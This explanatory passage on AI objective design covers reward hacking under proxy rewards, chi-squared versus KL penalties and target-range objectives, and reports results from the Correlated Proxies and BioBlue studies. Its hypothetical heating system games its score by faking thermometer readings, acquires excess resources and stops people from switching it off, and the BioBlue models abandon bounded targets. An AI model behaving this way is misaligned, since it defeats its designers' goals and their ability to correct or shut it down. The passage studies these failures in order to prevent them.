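A penalty can also keep a system close to known behaviour while still letting it learn. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that, before anyone optimises it, correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

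In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as the self-driving cars drive much as people do. After being optimised for average speed, they blocked the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

Human drivers almost never do this, so the penalty discourages situations that are rare under the base policy. Let r be the original correlation. Let G and P be the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under that policy. The guarantee is

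G ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the frequencies of states and actions have changed. Suppose r is 0.8. If P is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25, the true reward has risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If P is 0.5 but χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

Engineers who train language models usually penalise the KL divergence instead, which rises less when training makes rare behaviour more common. Suppose the base model gives some nonsensical answer once in a million times and the trained model gives it once in a hundred. This adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but about 100 to χ².

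The usual penalty also compares only the actions in each situation, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions but took patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in how often each situation occurs.

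They compared the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the true reward, with higher numbers better, for the best strength of each penalty.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
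| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The new penalty made the largest difference on the blood glucose task, where training on the true reward scored −43.4. It recovered little of the possible improvement on the pandemic task, compared with the −2.65 scored by training on the true reward. For single chat answers, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent, and the small advantage of χ² over KL was within the variation between runs.

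These comparisons are favourable to the penalties because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each one, which designers who have only a proxy can't do. But the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one, so a poor guess does less harm.

Counting situations as well as actions gives the method some protection against changes in people and options. If the state includes users' tastes, the penalty discourages a recommender from producing tastes that are rare under the base policy. It also discourages a system from draining marshes if the base policy seldom does. The method needs a record of ordinary behaviour, rather than the list of auxiliary goals that penalties for closing options need. But the correlation has to hold for the people the system now serves, and outside events may have changed them since the designers measured it. The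 method also inherits the faults of the base policy, so a system that stays close to an addictive news feed will remain addictive.

### Aiming for a range

All these remedies keep a measure that rewards more of something and restrain the system that pursues it. A target range changes the measure itself. If a room should stay between L and H degrees, its score at temperature x can be

−max(0, L − x, x − H).

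The score is zero anywhere in the range and falls as the temperature moves away from it. For several quantities with targets tᵢ, designers can use

−Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)².

Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than two small ones. Suppose food and water both have a target of 10. Having 10 of one and 4 of the other scores −36, while having 7 of each scores −18, although the total is 14 in both cases. A system with this objective can't make up for a severe lack of water by collecting more food.

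As with answer length, a target range doesn't protect features that the measure omits or limit what a system will do to make sure it stays in the range. Suppose a heating system gets one point for each of the year's 8,760 hours that a building spends in its target temperature range. An ordinary boiler scores 8,700, a spare boiler raises this to 8,750, and a private power station raises it to 8,759. Preventing anyone from switching the system off might add part of the last point. A system that maximises the expected score has a reason to take every one of these steps, even though the target is modest.

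The designers could tell the system to accept any plan that achieves 8,700 hours. This removes the reason to build the power station but doesn't rule it out, since the power station also meets the requirement. Subtracting points for the resources a plan uses works better. If the power station loses the equivalent of 10,000 points, nine more hours in the range don't justify it. However, the penalty has to cover everything the system might use up, which brings back the problem of unmentioned features. Quantilising over ordinary heating plans would make the power station unlikely without requiring a list of those resources.

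A target range is also no harder to fake than a maximum. The heating system could keep a small heater next to the thermometer and let the rest of the building go cold. An independent thermometer would catch this, for the same reason that it helps to keep a model's grades separate from its reward. If the range depends on what the occupants find comfortable, the system could cool the building gradually until they got used to the cold.

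*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to bounded targets over long runs. Its simulations draw on biology and economics and describe the situation to the model in a few numbers. In some, the model has to keep one or more quantities near a target. In others, it has to use a resource sustainably or balance several goals with diminishing returns.

The models generally managed a single target but did less well with a shared demand on a resource over time. When they had to balance several goals, they sometimes began to increase one quantity without limit and neglected the others. They went wrong at different points in a run, but then tended to behave in one of a few typical ways.

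The failures show that a model can abandon a bounded target after meeting it for many steps, so a short test may miss the problem. They don't show that a bounded reward function produces unbounded behaviour, because the models received these targets as instructions and were not trained on the corresponding score. Newer models may do better. The simulations also let the models adjust only a few numbers, which gave them little opportunity to do anything like building a power station.
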